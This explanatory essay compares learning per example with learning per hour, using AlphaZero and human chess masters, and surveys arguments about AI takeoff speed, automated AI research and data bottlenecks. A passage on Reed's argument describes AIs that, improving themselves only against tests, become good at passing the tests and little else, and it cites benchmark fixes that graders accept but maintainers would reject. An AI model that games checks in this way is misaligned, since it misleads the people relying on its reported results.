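# Learning per example and learning per hour in AI and humans, and which of them sets the pace of AI takeoff

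## The two measures, with chess as the worked example

A learner can be fast by learning a lot from each example or by becoming competent in little calendar time. In people the two usually go together, since someone who needs fewer lessons tends to finish the course sooner. But an AI program can need hundreds of times more practice than a person and still finish in an afternoon, because it practises quickly and runs many practice sessions at once. Researchers disagree about which kind of speed to use when judging how fast AI might move beyond human ability.

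A *sample* is one unit of experience that a learner learns from, such as a game, a sentence, a demonstration or an experiment. *Sample efficiency* is how few samples a learner needs to reach a stated level of skill. *Wall-clock learning speed* is how little calendar time it needs to reach that level, however many samples it uses. A figure for either measure means little unless the level is stated, because a learner that quickly gets past beginners may take very long to get past masters.

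*Takeoff* is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last weeks or months, and a slow one decades. The faster it is, the less time governments, companies and the public would have to notice and respond. Because takeoff speed is about calendar time, wall-clock learning speed seems the most direct measure to watch, but when samples are slow to collect, the number a learner needs may also determine how long takeoff lasts.

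Chess is a good place to see how the two measures relate, because there are decent figures for both a machine and for people.

### How AlphaZero learns

The machine is AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, the Japanese game shogi and the board game Go from only the rules.

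Since the 1950s, chess programs have combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scores positions (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). In older programs, strong human players helped write the evaluation function by hand. AlphaZero replaces the handwritten function with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in a board position and outputs a list of probabilities, p, for the moves a player might make, and a single number, v, which forecasts how the game will end.

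During training, AlphaZero uses these guesses to run a search of 800 simulations before every move. Each simulation follows one line of play forward from the current position, favouring moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The number of times the simulations tried each move from the current position then determines a new list of probabilities, π. This list is usually better than the network's first guess because the search looks at what could follow each move.

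AlphaZero then plays a move, choosing each with probability proportional to its visits, and does the same for the other side. This is self-play, a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a system learns from games it plays against itself. A little random noise in each search leads it to sometimes try moves it would otherwise neglect. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

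Last comes the update. The training procedure adjusts the weights, θ, so as to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network's forecast was far from the actual result. The second is large when its guesses about moves were far from what the search found. The third, with a small constant c, keeps the weights from growing without limit. So the network learns to guess what the search found without having to search, the next search starts from a better guess, and the cycle repeats.

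AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 700,000 updates. Each update used 4,096 positions, and AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself. Five thousand of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips built for neural networks, played the games, while 64 second-generation TPUs did the updating. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the engine that had won the 2016 computer chess championship, after four hours and 300,000 updates. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the finished program won 28 games and lost none. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), a later account for general readers, gives the same times but reports a longer match of 1,000 games, with 155 wins and six losses.

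### How a person gets to master level

The best figures for people come from Argentina. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, Gobet and Campitelli (2007) asked 104 players, most of them in the clubs and tournaments of Buenos Aires, how many hours a week they had spent on chess in each year of their lives. They then used old rating lists to find when a player had first reached 2200 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. A rating of 2200 counts as master level, and grandmasters are usually above 2500.

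The 34 players for whom they could do this had put in 11,053 hours on average. That is near the low end of the estimate in Simon and Chase's 1973 paper on chess skill, which put a master's playing and study at 10,000 to 50,000 hours and held that nobody becomes a grandmaster without about a decade of intense commitment. But the hours varied widely. The fastest of the 34 needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, and some players in the sample had passed 25,000 hours without becoming masters. There are also exceptions to the decade rule. Magnus Carlsen, who says he hardly played until he was eight, was a grandmaster at thirteen. The hours are also approximate, because they rely on people's memories of their past habits.

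These figures are in hours, but the comparison needs numbers of games, so the following estimate is only an illustration. A future master who plays ten games a day for ten years plays 36,500 games. AlphaZero had played about 19 million when it overtook Stockfish, assuming its games were spread evenly over its updates. On these assumptions, the human needs about 500 times fewer games. But ten years is 87,600 hours and AlphaZero took four, so the human needs about 20,000 times more calendar time.

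Gobet and Campitelli's figures allow a rough check on the assumption of ten games a day. Their players spent an average of 6,727 hours playing or studying with others before they became masters. In the speed chess of the Buenos Aires clubs, each side has five minutes, so a game lasts ten minutes at most, and 36,500 games would take up to about 6,100 hours. Ten games a day is therefore just possible, but only if nearly all the shared practice was speed chess. Tournament games at three minutes a move last about five hours if both sides together make 100 moves, so 6,727 hours would hold only about 1,350 of them. The players' own reports also suggest fewer than ten games a day. The FIDE masters in the sample (the lowest of the three titles) played an average of 19 speed games a week, and the international masters 13. Only the three grandmasters, who averaged 122, played more than the 70 a week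 that the illustration assumes.

So the figure of 500 probably understates the human's efficiency per game actually played. With 1,350 games, the figure would be 14,000.

### From games to hours

A learner can need 500 times more games than another and still finish 20,000 times sooner if each game takes it far less time and it plays many games at once.

AlphaZero spent 40 milliseconds on each move in training. If both sides together make about 100 moves, a game takes four seconds. At that rate, playing 44 million games one after another would take 176 million seconds, or over five and a half years. AlphaZero played them in nine hours, so about 5,400 games must have been in progress at any moment. That is close to the number of chips playing the games, so each chip seems to have played roughly one game at a time.

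The person's 36,500 games over ten years come to one every 2.4 hours, including time for sleep and school. AlphaZero played each game in four seconds, about 2,200 times faster, and played 5,000 games at once, so it went through games some 11 million times faster than the person did. It needed about 500 times as many games, which reduces its overall speed advantage to the factor of 20,000.

In general terms, if N is the number of samples, d the time that one of them takes and P the number that run at once, the calendar time T is

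T ≈ N × d / P

with one limit. Learning proceeds in serial steps, updates that must each wait for the one before, and T cannot fall below the number of these steps multiplied by the time that each takes, however large P becomes. AlphaZero's 300,000 updates on the way past Stockfish took about 48 milliseconds apiece.

In the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) does the same calculation for an earlier run in Go. The program played 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move, or about eight years of thinking time. The run took three days, which works out to about a thousand games in parallel.

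AlphaZero's three games show that the two measures diverge even for a single algorithm on the same hardware. In each game, Silver and colleagues compared it with a strong existing program and reported the time and the number of updates it took to surpass that program. We can estimate how many games it had played by then if we again assume that they were spread evenly over the updates.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
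|---|---|---|---|
| Program overtaken | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Updates by then | 300,000 | 110,000 | 165,000 |
| Games by then (estimate) | 19 million | 4 million | 5 million |
| Time per move in training | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Calendar time | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |

AlphaZero needed about a quarter as many games for Go as for chess but twice as much time, because it spent five times as long on each move and Go games have more moves. (The 2018 account gives an even longer time for Go, 30 hours, from a run that lasted 13 days.) The three opponents were not equally strong, so the table cannot show which game is hardest to learn. But Go ranks ahead of chess by sample efficiency and behind it by training time.

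The formula also shows why the distinction hardly comes up for people. A chess student can't be copied ten times to play in ten clubs and then combine what the copies learned, so P is 1. And d can't fall below the time a person needs to think and move. That leaves only N to improve, so for people, learning from fewer examples is nearly the same as learning sooner. The two differ much only for a learner that can run in many copies or much faster than a person.

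A learner that needs far more samples can still finish sooner only if its samples are short enough or enough of them can run at once. Chess is close to the most favourable case. A game needs nothing outside the computer, and the program has the rules, so it can work out exactly what every move leads to. Suppose instead that each sample were an experiment lasting a week, with room for 5,000 of them at a time. A learner that needed 19 million samples would take 73 years, and one that needed 36,500 would take less than two months. Only the sample length has changed, but the 500-fold disadvantage in N now decides the outcome. In chess it did not matter, because d was so small and P so large.

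### What the comparison leaves out

The figures of 500 and 20,000 are rough, and the ways in which they are rough do not all point in the same direction.

The most obvious fault is that the two learners did not reach the same level. The person in the illustration becomes a master, while AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, which no human player can match. A computer had already beaten the human world champion in 1997, and programs kept improving for the next twenty years. AlphaZero started from random play, so it must have passed through master strength with fewer games and in less time than the figures above. Comparing the two at master level would make the gap in games smaller and the gap in time larger. If AlphaZero reached that level after a tenth of its 19 million games (an illustrative guess), it would still have needed about fifty times as many games as the human.

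Not all of AlphaZero's strength is learned, either. When Silver and colleagues measured its rating during training, they gave it one second per move, enough to search about 80,000 positions. A human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, according to the 2018 account. AlphaZero therefore surpassed Stockfish partly because it could search far more possible positions than a person can, in addition to what it learned from its games.

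People also learn from games they don't play. Of the 11,053 hours that Gobet and Campitelli's players needed, 4,325 were spent studying alone. Campitelli and Gobet (2007), in *The role of practice in chess*, found that reading books and using databases of games were important for reaching a high level. Each master game that a student plays through from a book is also a sample. If we again make an assumption, that a student got through ten such games an hour for all 4,325 hours, this would add some 43,000 games to the 36,500, and the factor of 500 would drop to about 240. Books also contain other people's conclusions, which AlphaZero had to find for itself. A human beginner also starts with a prior, which is everything he already knows or assumes about plans, threats and opponents.

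Even with these corrections, the person learns from far fewer games and the machine finishes learning far sooner. The corrections do affect any argument that depends on the exact ratio, so no such argument should rely on the figure of 500.

The four hours cover only the training run, and most of the work had been done before it started. AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had built for Go, and it took over nearly all of that program's settings, including search settings that the earlier project had tuned with a separate optimisation procedure. AlphaGo Zero in turn followed AlphaGo, and both came after decades of attempts to get a program to learn chess. Silver and colleagues list several. NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13 per cent of its games against an ordinary chess program. KnightCap reached human master level around 2000, but its makers had set the initial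 values of the pieces by hand. Meep beat international masters in 13 games out of 15 in 2009, with an evaluation built on handcrafted features. It would be odd to count all of this time as AlphaZero's learning time, just as one does not count the centuries that went into opening theory as a chess student's. But it matters for takeoff, because how soon a new ability will exist depends on the time it takes to invent the learner as well as the time the learner takes to train.

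Sample efficiency also leaves out the hardware. With five chips instead of 5,000, the same program playing the same games would have needed about five and a half months to surpass Stockfish, but its sample efficiency would have been the same. Wall-clock speed depends on the amount of hardware as well as on the learner and the task.

Neither measure captures a third quantity, the total amount of computation that training takes. Running chips in parallel barely changes this total, since 5,000 chips for four hours and five chips for 4,000 hours both come to 20,000 chip-hours. Sample efficiency doesn't determine it either, because a learner can use much or little computation on each sample. If AlphaZero searched ten times longer before every move and so needed half as many games, it would be twice as sample-efficient, but playing those games would take five times as much computation.

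OpenAI's analysis of algorithmic efficiency distinguishes computation, sample efficiency and training speed. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the reduction over time in the computation needed to train a given ability, and estimates that AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero a year later with an eighth of the computation. It treats sample efficiency as a separate measure that is important where data are scarce, and training speed as a measure of how well the learning can run in parallel. The computation figures cover only the final training run, so, like the training times, they leave out earlier trial runs and abandoned designs. Cost also limits P in the formula above, because a laboratory can shorten its training by running more samples at once only as long as it has chips to run them on.

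## The view that calendar time is what counts

AlphaZero needed far more practice than a human would, but it surpassed the best chess engine within hours. Some writers on takeoff expect the same of AI in general. They think the number of examples an AI needs hardly matters, because it affects everyone else only if it delays the AI, and computers can usually work through the examples fast enough to prevent a delay. The three arguments for this view concern arrival dates, parallel practice and copying.

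### Arrival dates, parallel practice and copying

Suppose two laboratories finish systems on the same day, and each system can do the work of a good software engineer. One learned from a thousand projects and the other from a billion. Rival companies have the same amount of time to catch up with either system, and governments have the same amount of time to pass a law. So the number of examples matters only through its effect on when a system is finished.

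This is right, but the two systems are equal only at the job they have already learned. If the job changes, one may adapt after a few projects while the other needs millions more. Rivals and governments would soon notice that difference, so sample efficiency can still matter after an AI has arrived.

The argument from parallel practice is that short samples (a small d) and many parallel runs (a large P) can more than make up for the large number of samples a machine needs (N), as they did in chess. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, is a more extreme case than AlphaZero. According to a 2026 post on LessWrong, AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of human games and then 13,300 years of self-play before it reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. A person can become competitive in well under a year. But StarCraft II had been on sale for only nine years when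 AlphaStar reached that league in 2019, so the self-play must have accumulated at least 1,400 times faster than real time.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), imagines someone who has to read all the public code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, before becoming a competent programmer. A human life is too short for that much reading, and nobody would pay to train such a person. AI companies can train a model on that much code because they can use as much hardware as they can afford.

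Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also makes the argument from copying, although most of his essay is about how badly AI models compare with people in sample efficiency. A developer pays for training once, and the trained model then runs in many copies. The waste in training is therefore spread over billions of sessions. If training costs C, the model serves M sessions and each session costs r to run, the full cost of a session is

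C / M + r

Suppose that training a model costs a billion dollars and the model serves a billion sessions. Training then adds one dollar to the cost of each session. A model that cost a tenth as much to train would save ninety cents a session, which is useful but would rarely decide whether a business uses the model. Every new human worker, by contrast, has to be trained individually. The Argentine chess masters trained for about 11,000 hours each, and the next master will also have to do his own training.

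Copying a trained model saves time as well as money. A field gains human experts only as fast as people can learn it, but once one model has learned a skill, the number of copies can grow as fast as chips become available to run them. Even if the training took years, the skill could then spread within days.

However, the argument shows only that wasteful training can pay for itself, not that it will be quick. Revenue from a billion sessions can buy more chips and so raise P, but it can't shorten an experiment that takes a week or let the learner skip serial steps. The argument also holds only if M is large. Bookkeeping is common enough to justify almost any amount of training, but knowing the quirks of one factory's machines is useful only there. Patel applies the argument to common office tasks. He is doubtful about jobs that regularly bring up problems far from anything in the training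 data, which he thinks include software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

Low sample efficiency can also be a choice. The LessWrong post points out that internet text is abundant, so training on more of it has usually been cheaper than getting the most out of each page. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, but developers have generally preferred new text. The number of examples a learner uses is therefore a poor guide to how soon it could finish when examples are this plentiful. Developers would have to find other methods where examples are scarce, and those may require more computation.

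### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed about this kind of evidence in October 2017, just after DeepMind published its results on AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and Hanson is an economist. Years earlier, they had debated whether a single AI project might suddenly outrun the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought AI would depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies, so no one project could get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought the learner's basic design, its architecture, could matter far more.

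In his short essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky claimed the new program as evidence for his side. AlphaGo Zero had seen no human games, yet it was better than any human after three days of self-play. It had discarded everything people had learned about Go over centuries and played better as a result. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far out of any professional's reach in two years. Most of his case for a fast takeoff had been about AI that improves its own design, but this rise was similarly steep without any such self-improvement.

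The two-year period is the better guide to takeoff, because it includes the time people spent designing the programs. In his essay, Yudkowsky reasons entirely in calendar time and does not mention the number of games, which was nearly five million.

Hanson replied that success at a board game is little evidence of general ability. He had already accepted that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but he doubted that one system could overtake the whole world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science has long had simple tools that outdo people at jobs such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he regarded AlphaGo Zero as another of these. He argued that most practical problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that most of the work goes into managing the complexity. He thought progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and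 he had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

Hanson's objection is about breadth, so it would stand even if AlphaGo Zero had needed only a hundred games. Later developments have weakened part of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models (neural networks that learn by predicting text). A single simple design with a lot of computation had beaten many specialised programs, without further training for each task. General tools have turned out to be broader than Hanson expected, and his timescale of centuries now looks much too long.

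But Hanson's picture of many suppliers has held up better. Patel describes an industry that already earns billions of dollars a year by providing AI developers with examples of skilled work. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write model answers, draw up marking schemes and explain their reasoning. If a laboratory has to buy skills one at a time, it is hard to see how it could leave the rest of the economy behind in three days.

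Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. He conceded that Go is a closed system, in which a program can produce all its own experience, so Hanson's side could say that the wider world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker can't learn quickly. Yudkowsky called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because he thought the world would end if it were false, and he proposed writing it down and watching for evidence against it. His evidence was that people had needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days, although they had all the necessary facts about Go. That is good evidence that people are slow to work out what follows from the facts they have, but it isn't evidence of how quickly an AI could gather facts that nobody has collected.

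### Milder versions of the view

More recent defenders usually claim less than Yudkowsky did. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, replied to Patel's essay that worrying about sample efficiency is like spending a career on one's weaknesses instead of building on one's strengths. The brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but Lambert thought that achieving it in machines might take $100 trillion of research and development. Nobody can predict when such a breakthrough will come. He was certain that the next models, built with existing methods, would transform society, so he thought people should concentrate on those.

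This is advice about where to put effort and a forecast that inefficient AI will have large effects. It leaves open how long it would take to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it. One commenter on the LessWrong post made a similar forecast but expected a slow takeoff. He expected larger language models to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, even if they stayed inefficient learners. But he thought that without a breakthrough in learning, such an AGI would pick up deep skills slowly, so superintelligence would not follow quickly.

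Patel agreed with Lambert that labs should keep scaling up what works. He added that if inefficient models are already this useful, a model that learned as efficiently as a person and could be copied and sped up would be much more alarming. So Lambert's optimism about current methods is no reason to think sample efficiency has stopped mattering.

A discussion under *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, dealt with takeoff more directly. The post compares three expectations of how AI will enter a new line of work, such as industrial design. Economists tend to expect that people will have to do research and development to fit the AI to the task. Researchers who focus on language models expect other AIs to do this work. Byrnes expects that this work won't be necessary. He thinks a future kind of AI, unlike today's language models, will pick up new jobs the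 way a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours.

One commenter saw little practical difference between an AI that learns a job by itself and one that learns it from a training course built by other AIs. Either way, the AI ends up able to do the job, so the choice matters little for takeoff speed as long as the process is fast and cheap. The commenter added that people would also gain from preparing their own training material for hard tasks. As in the argument from copying, the effort would be even more worthwhile if everyone could share what one person had learned, as copies of an AI can.

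Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. To train a language model to do that, a developer might collect emails and files from many successful owners or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. Human owners do neither. Gathering this material is often slow or expensive, and sometimes the right data do not exist. Byrnes accepted that if the work were always as quick, cheap and feasible as human learning, its exact form would matter little for takeoff. The commenter accepted that the difference was real but expected it to have little effect on the speed of takeoff, and thought an AGI could probably learn something as easy as running a restaurant without a special course. They therefore agreed that the time and cost of acquiring a skill were what mattered, but disagreed about how often training material would be quick to get.

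### Where practice is cheap

The argument from arrival dates holds in any field if the systems are equally able. The argument from parallel practice holds only where a developer can generate experience faster than real time or in many places at once. Copying works wherever many users need the same skill, but it can't speed up the first round of learning. So the case for ignoring sample efficiency is weak in fields where experience is hard to get.

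Its defenders can reply that takeoff may not need every field. If AI systems could take over AI research, progress there might raise their abilities everywhere else, and AI research may be a field where practice is easy to arrange. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this case in Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). A developer can give a model research exercises small enough to run on eight chips, such as training an image classifier or getting a small language model to a given level of accuracy in half the usual time, and a computer can score the result. A researcher who wants to double the speed of training can also see when he is halfway there, while someone attempting a mathematical proof often can't tell how close he is. Researchers can usually combine separate improvements.

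In the formula, these exercises have a small d and allow a large P, like games of chess. Greenblatt expects practice on them to carry over to real research. His central guess is that once AI matches the best human researchers in this field, one year could bring four or five years' worth of progress at the present rate.

Greenblatt thinks the weakest point is the largest experiments. A full-scale training run uses so much hardware that a laboratory gets only a few attempts, so an AI has few chances to learn which decisions were good. He suggests that laboratories could train smaller models and so run more rounds, though the final model would be less capable, or get better at predicting large runs from small ones. Both would reduce the hardware needed for each sample, so the number of samples still seems to matter even in AI research.

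Patel was more worried about what happens outside the laboratory. A model might become excellent at AI research and still be poor at running a business or negotiating a trade deal, and nobody can turn either of those into a self-contained exercise. Greenblatt replied that he expects skill to carry over to such work, especially if developers train a model on many kinds of unfamiliar situations in which it has to learn as it goes. He also argued that the world could change radically without much transfer, because AI that was very good at designing chips, building factories and operating robots could transform the economy even if it was bad at politics. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns, when the ability to win over Parliament would hardly matter.

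This second reply makes social skill less important, but it brings back some of the slow experience that the first reply avoided. A model can train a small network many times in a day, but nobody can learn from a factory's faults until it has been built.

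## The view that real experience sets the pace

When each sample is an event in the outside world, such as a harvest, a court case or a year of trading, faster chips do not shorten d, the time that one sample takes. The number of samples that can run at once, P, depends on how many farms, courtrooms or shops a developer has access to, and these are much harder to add than chips. If d and P are fixed, calendar time, T ≈ N × d / P, is proportional to the number of samples needed, N, so a learner that needs ten times as many samples takes ten times as long. Learning per example and learning per hour are then nearly equivalent measures, as they are for people.

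In the restaurant example that Byrnes and his commenter argued about, suppose that a restaurant's first year counts as one sample and that a developer can afford to run 100 restaurants at a time. A learner that needs 2,000 samples will take twenty years, and one that needs 200 will take two. Reducing the number below 100 saves no more time, because each sample takes a year to collect. If each opening has to build on lessons from the one before, even a learner that needs only five restaurants will take five years.

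When each example takes a very long time to collect, learning time depends mainly on the wait for a single result. Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the extreme case of an AI that has to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. A more efficient learner could shorten that wait only by finding early signs that predict the outcome.

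### Work that keeps bringing up new problems

Patel's version of the argument starts with how developers teach models new skills. In reinforcement learning, a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, a checker picks out the ones that worked, and training makes similar attempts more likely. This works only if some attempts succeed. A thousand attempts will produce about ten successes if the model solves the problem once in a hundred tries, but almost certainly none if it solves it once in a billion. Patel thinks this is why developers also need so many worked examples from human experts, which raise the model's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

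The method suits jobs whose problems repeat. Patel gives bank tellers and travel agents as examples of work so predictable that machines took it over long before modern AI. But nobody can prepare worked examples of an unforeseen problem. A person who meets such a problem at work has to learn from that single case. A system that needs hundreds of cases will fail or have to wait until hundreds have come up.

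Patel made a related point in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that if companies were close to building an AI that learns like a human, it would make little sense to train so many skills into models in advance. He also rejected the common explanation that firms have been slow to use AI because new technology always takes time to spread. He borrowed a question from Byrnes about how skilled, experienced newcomers fit into an economy, and concluded that the models lacked the necessary abilities.

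Companies' behavior is weak evidence here, since a company that expected a much better learner in five years would still want to earn money from its current models. The argument from unfamiliar work also depends on whose experience one counts. If a problem comes up once in a forty-year career and a million people do the job, it comes up 25,000 times a year. Almost all of those people are seeing it for the first time, but a model working in all their offices could learn from thousands of cases within months if customers let the developer train on them.

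Pooling experience this way helps less with research, where the important problems often arise only once. According to Patel, the labs plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. He leaves open whether AIs that learn so inefficiently can solve the research problems that remain. He also bets that demand for software engineers will rise, but the outcome of that bet won't answer this question. He expects demand to rise largely because AI makes engineers more useful, which could happen whether or not AI handles unfamiliar problems well.

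### Learning on the job

In Byrnes's restaurant example, the human owner learns by running the restaurant. He makes mistakes, notices what he doesn't understand and asks about it. A language model can learn only after somebody has gathered or simulated the experience for it.

AIs would speed up only part of this preparation. They might write a restaurant simulator in a day, but they would still have to wait for owners to hand over their files, and for results from a real restaurant to find out whether the training had worked.

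Byrnes thinks the difference comes from how language models get their abilities. They mostly imitate human text, which lets them quickly learn what people already know but gives them no clear way to go beyond it. He thinks people can go beyond their examples, and he cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created after growing up without a grammatical language. He argues that a language model trained on no grammatical text would not start producing grammar.

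One possible remedy is a system that keeps retraining itself on whatever it encounters at work. In the discussion of a 2026 follow-up, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes conceded that something like this might work, but said the learning would then come from the code that assembles the data and updates the weights, not from imitation. For takeoff, what matters is how many cases this code needs before the system improves. A system that needed only one bad evening in the kitchen could keep up with a human restaurant owner, but one that needed ten thousand would not improve before the restaurant closed.

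The contrast between people and models is a little less sharp than Byrnes makes it, because people also use prepared training material and bring a great deal of earlier experience. Pilots train in simulators, business schools teach from collections of cases, and someone opening a first restaurant has usually eaten in hundreds and may have worked in several. But people need little new experience on top of this, and the new experience is what takes calendar time.

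Byrnes expects a fast takeoff. He thinks language models will never become AGI, but that the more humanlike learner he has in mind will go from looking irrelevant to being superintelligent within about two years at most, and possibly in almost no time. By then it would far surpass people in essentially every field. If the gain from each real example sets the pace, an efficient learner that can also run fast and in many copies should advance very quickly.

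### Reed's argument that the data do not exist

Patel and Byrnes both imply that a learner as efficient as a person would remove most of the delay. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, denies this in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He accepts that AIs may soon do all AI research, but he does not think a laboratory could then quickly reach superintelligence in every field without first deploying its systems in real-world work.

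Reed starts from the premise that skill needs practice. He observes that AI models become good at what they have had a chance to practise, rather than getting better at everything together. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to practise law. Developers now add many skills one at a time, by building an exercise for each failure they notice. Reed sees no reason why this unevenness should end once AIs take over AI research.

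Reed argues that models have nothing to practise on for most tasks, because text on the internet describes the work, comments on it or gives advice about it, but seldom records the steps of doing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He doubts that a model would learn how to become president by learning to predict every word of a president's biography. Programming is the main exception, because the code is itself the work. He guesses that without the internet, bringing coding models this far would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is a year of full-time work for five million people. He thinks most tasks are now in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

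Reed disagrees with Patel and Byrnes on this point. A more efficient learner gets more out of the data it has, but even a thousandfold improvement in efficiency doesn't help if it has no data. Reed also doubts that laboratories have improved sample efficiency much so far. He cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the gains in what models achieve per unit of computation to better data.

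He also does not think AIs could simulate the missing practice. They would have to know whether success in the simulation meant success outside it, and tests are an imperfect guide to that even in programming. In SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept, according to Reed. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On this view, AIs that improved themselves only against tests would become very good at the tests and little else.

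Reed's other reason for doubting simulation, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want when they buy, refuse or bargain, and until they do, the information does not exist anywhere, so even a perfectly intelligent simulator could not supply it. Reed gives the example of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the plan is nearly worthless about five minutes into the game.

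He concludes that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait until companies have used AI throughout the economy and collected data on how it performs. A laboratory could instead build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras, but he expects that to be slow and expensive too. Either way, the rest of the world would see much of the takeoff as it happened. Companies and countries with records of real work would have something the laboratories need.

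### Whether people face the same shortage

People become experts in these jobs without better records to learn from, so a lack of records doesn't make learning impossible. Nobody becomes a negotiator by studying a million recorded negotiations. Before the internet, programmers learned from manuals, colleagues and practice. Reed's tens of billions of hours therefore reflect both how much data current models need and how little the world has recorded.

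Reed can answer that people learn by doing the work, which an AI confined to a data centre cannot do. People have also spent decades among others before they first run a business or negotiate a treaty. This defends his claim about isolated AIs well, since no learner can discover how customers will respond to something new without dealing with customers. But it does not show that an AI will take long to learn once it starts doing the work. It will get data from the first day, and how soon it becomes good will then depend on how many cases it needs.

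Reed's board game shows how much sample efficiency can matter. Suppose two learners have read everything about Twilight Imperium but never played it, and each now plays continuously at a single table. One needs ten games to become a strong player, which takes five days, while the other needs ten thousand, which takes almost fourteen years. Reed is right that neither can skip the games, but the difference in time comes entirely from sample efficiency.

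The argument from Hayek also applies to humans. Human entrepreneurs don't know what customers will want, so they guess, open for business and adjust. An AI that adjusted as well as they do would be at no special disadvantage, and its copies could share what they learned from opening thousands of businesses.

The relevant data are also probably never quite zero. Byrnes pointed out that people often do things nobody has done before, and asked what sample efficiency could mean when there are no samples. A commenter replied that one can still compare how much an AI and a person learn from the same data when some learning takes place. People who do something new also draw on other experience, and how much of it is relevant depends on the learner. Human chess players learn from books, for example, but chess commentary would have been useless to AlphaZero, which learned only from games. A better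 learner may therefore be able to learn from data that a worse one cannot use.

Reed considers an AI that leaves the data centre knowing little about the world but able to learn extremely fast. He doubts that AIs could invent such a learner in isolation, because they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method was best. He says evolution had such problems to work with. But evolution never tested the human brain on chess or contract law, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that learning methods carry over to new fields far better than trained networks do.

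Reed told Transformer that the delay would probably be several years. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, described the work aloud and helped the AI when it had problems, he expected it to take months to collect enough recordings to begin. He thought the first attempt would fail and that developers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. Some of that delay would affect any learner, because companies have to agree to the recording and some factory faults are rare. But a new engineer at TSMC can become useful without months of recordings of all his colleagues, so an AI that learned as efficiently as that engineer should avoid much of the remaining delay.

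The delay may also begin earlier than Reed's argument suggests. One reader of Reed's essay expected companies to keep deploying AI in the industries where deployment is easiest, and expected the models to become more general as they learned from it. The models would then already have some of the experience that is slow to gather by the time AIs took over AI research.

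## The view that fast learners will soon invent efficient ones

On a third view, both measures matter, one after the other. AI first gets ahead in AI research, where practice is quick and a learner can succeed even if it needs many examples. It then uses that lead to invent a learning method that needs few examples, and only then takes on work where experience is slow to collect. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, makes this case in his article on data bottlenecks, which Forethought published on 8 September 2026.

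Davidson accepts much of what Patel and Reed say about current models. He agrees that today's methods would need a huge amount of data to learn every job in the economy, but he doesn't expect those methods to do that learning.

### Three phases

Davidson divides the path into three phases, which he expects to overlap. In the first, companies keep scaling up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. He has studied this phase least, but he thinks a lack of data could delay it significantly. AI has plenty of code to learn from but very little data that shows research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. If skills learned through reinforcement learning keep transferring poorly between tasks, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build exercises for most parts of the researchers' work.

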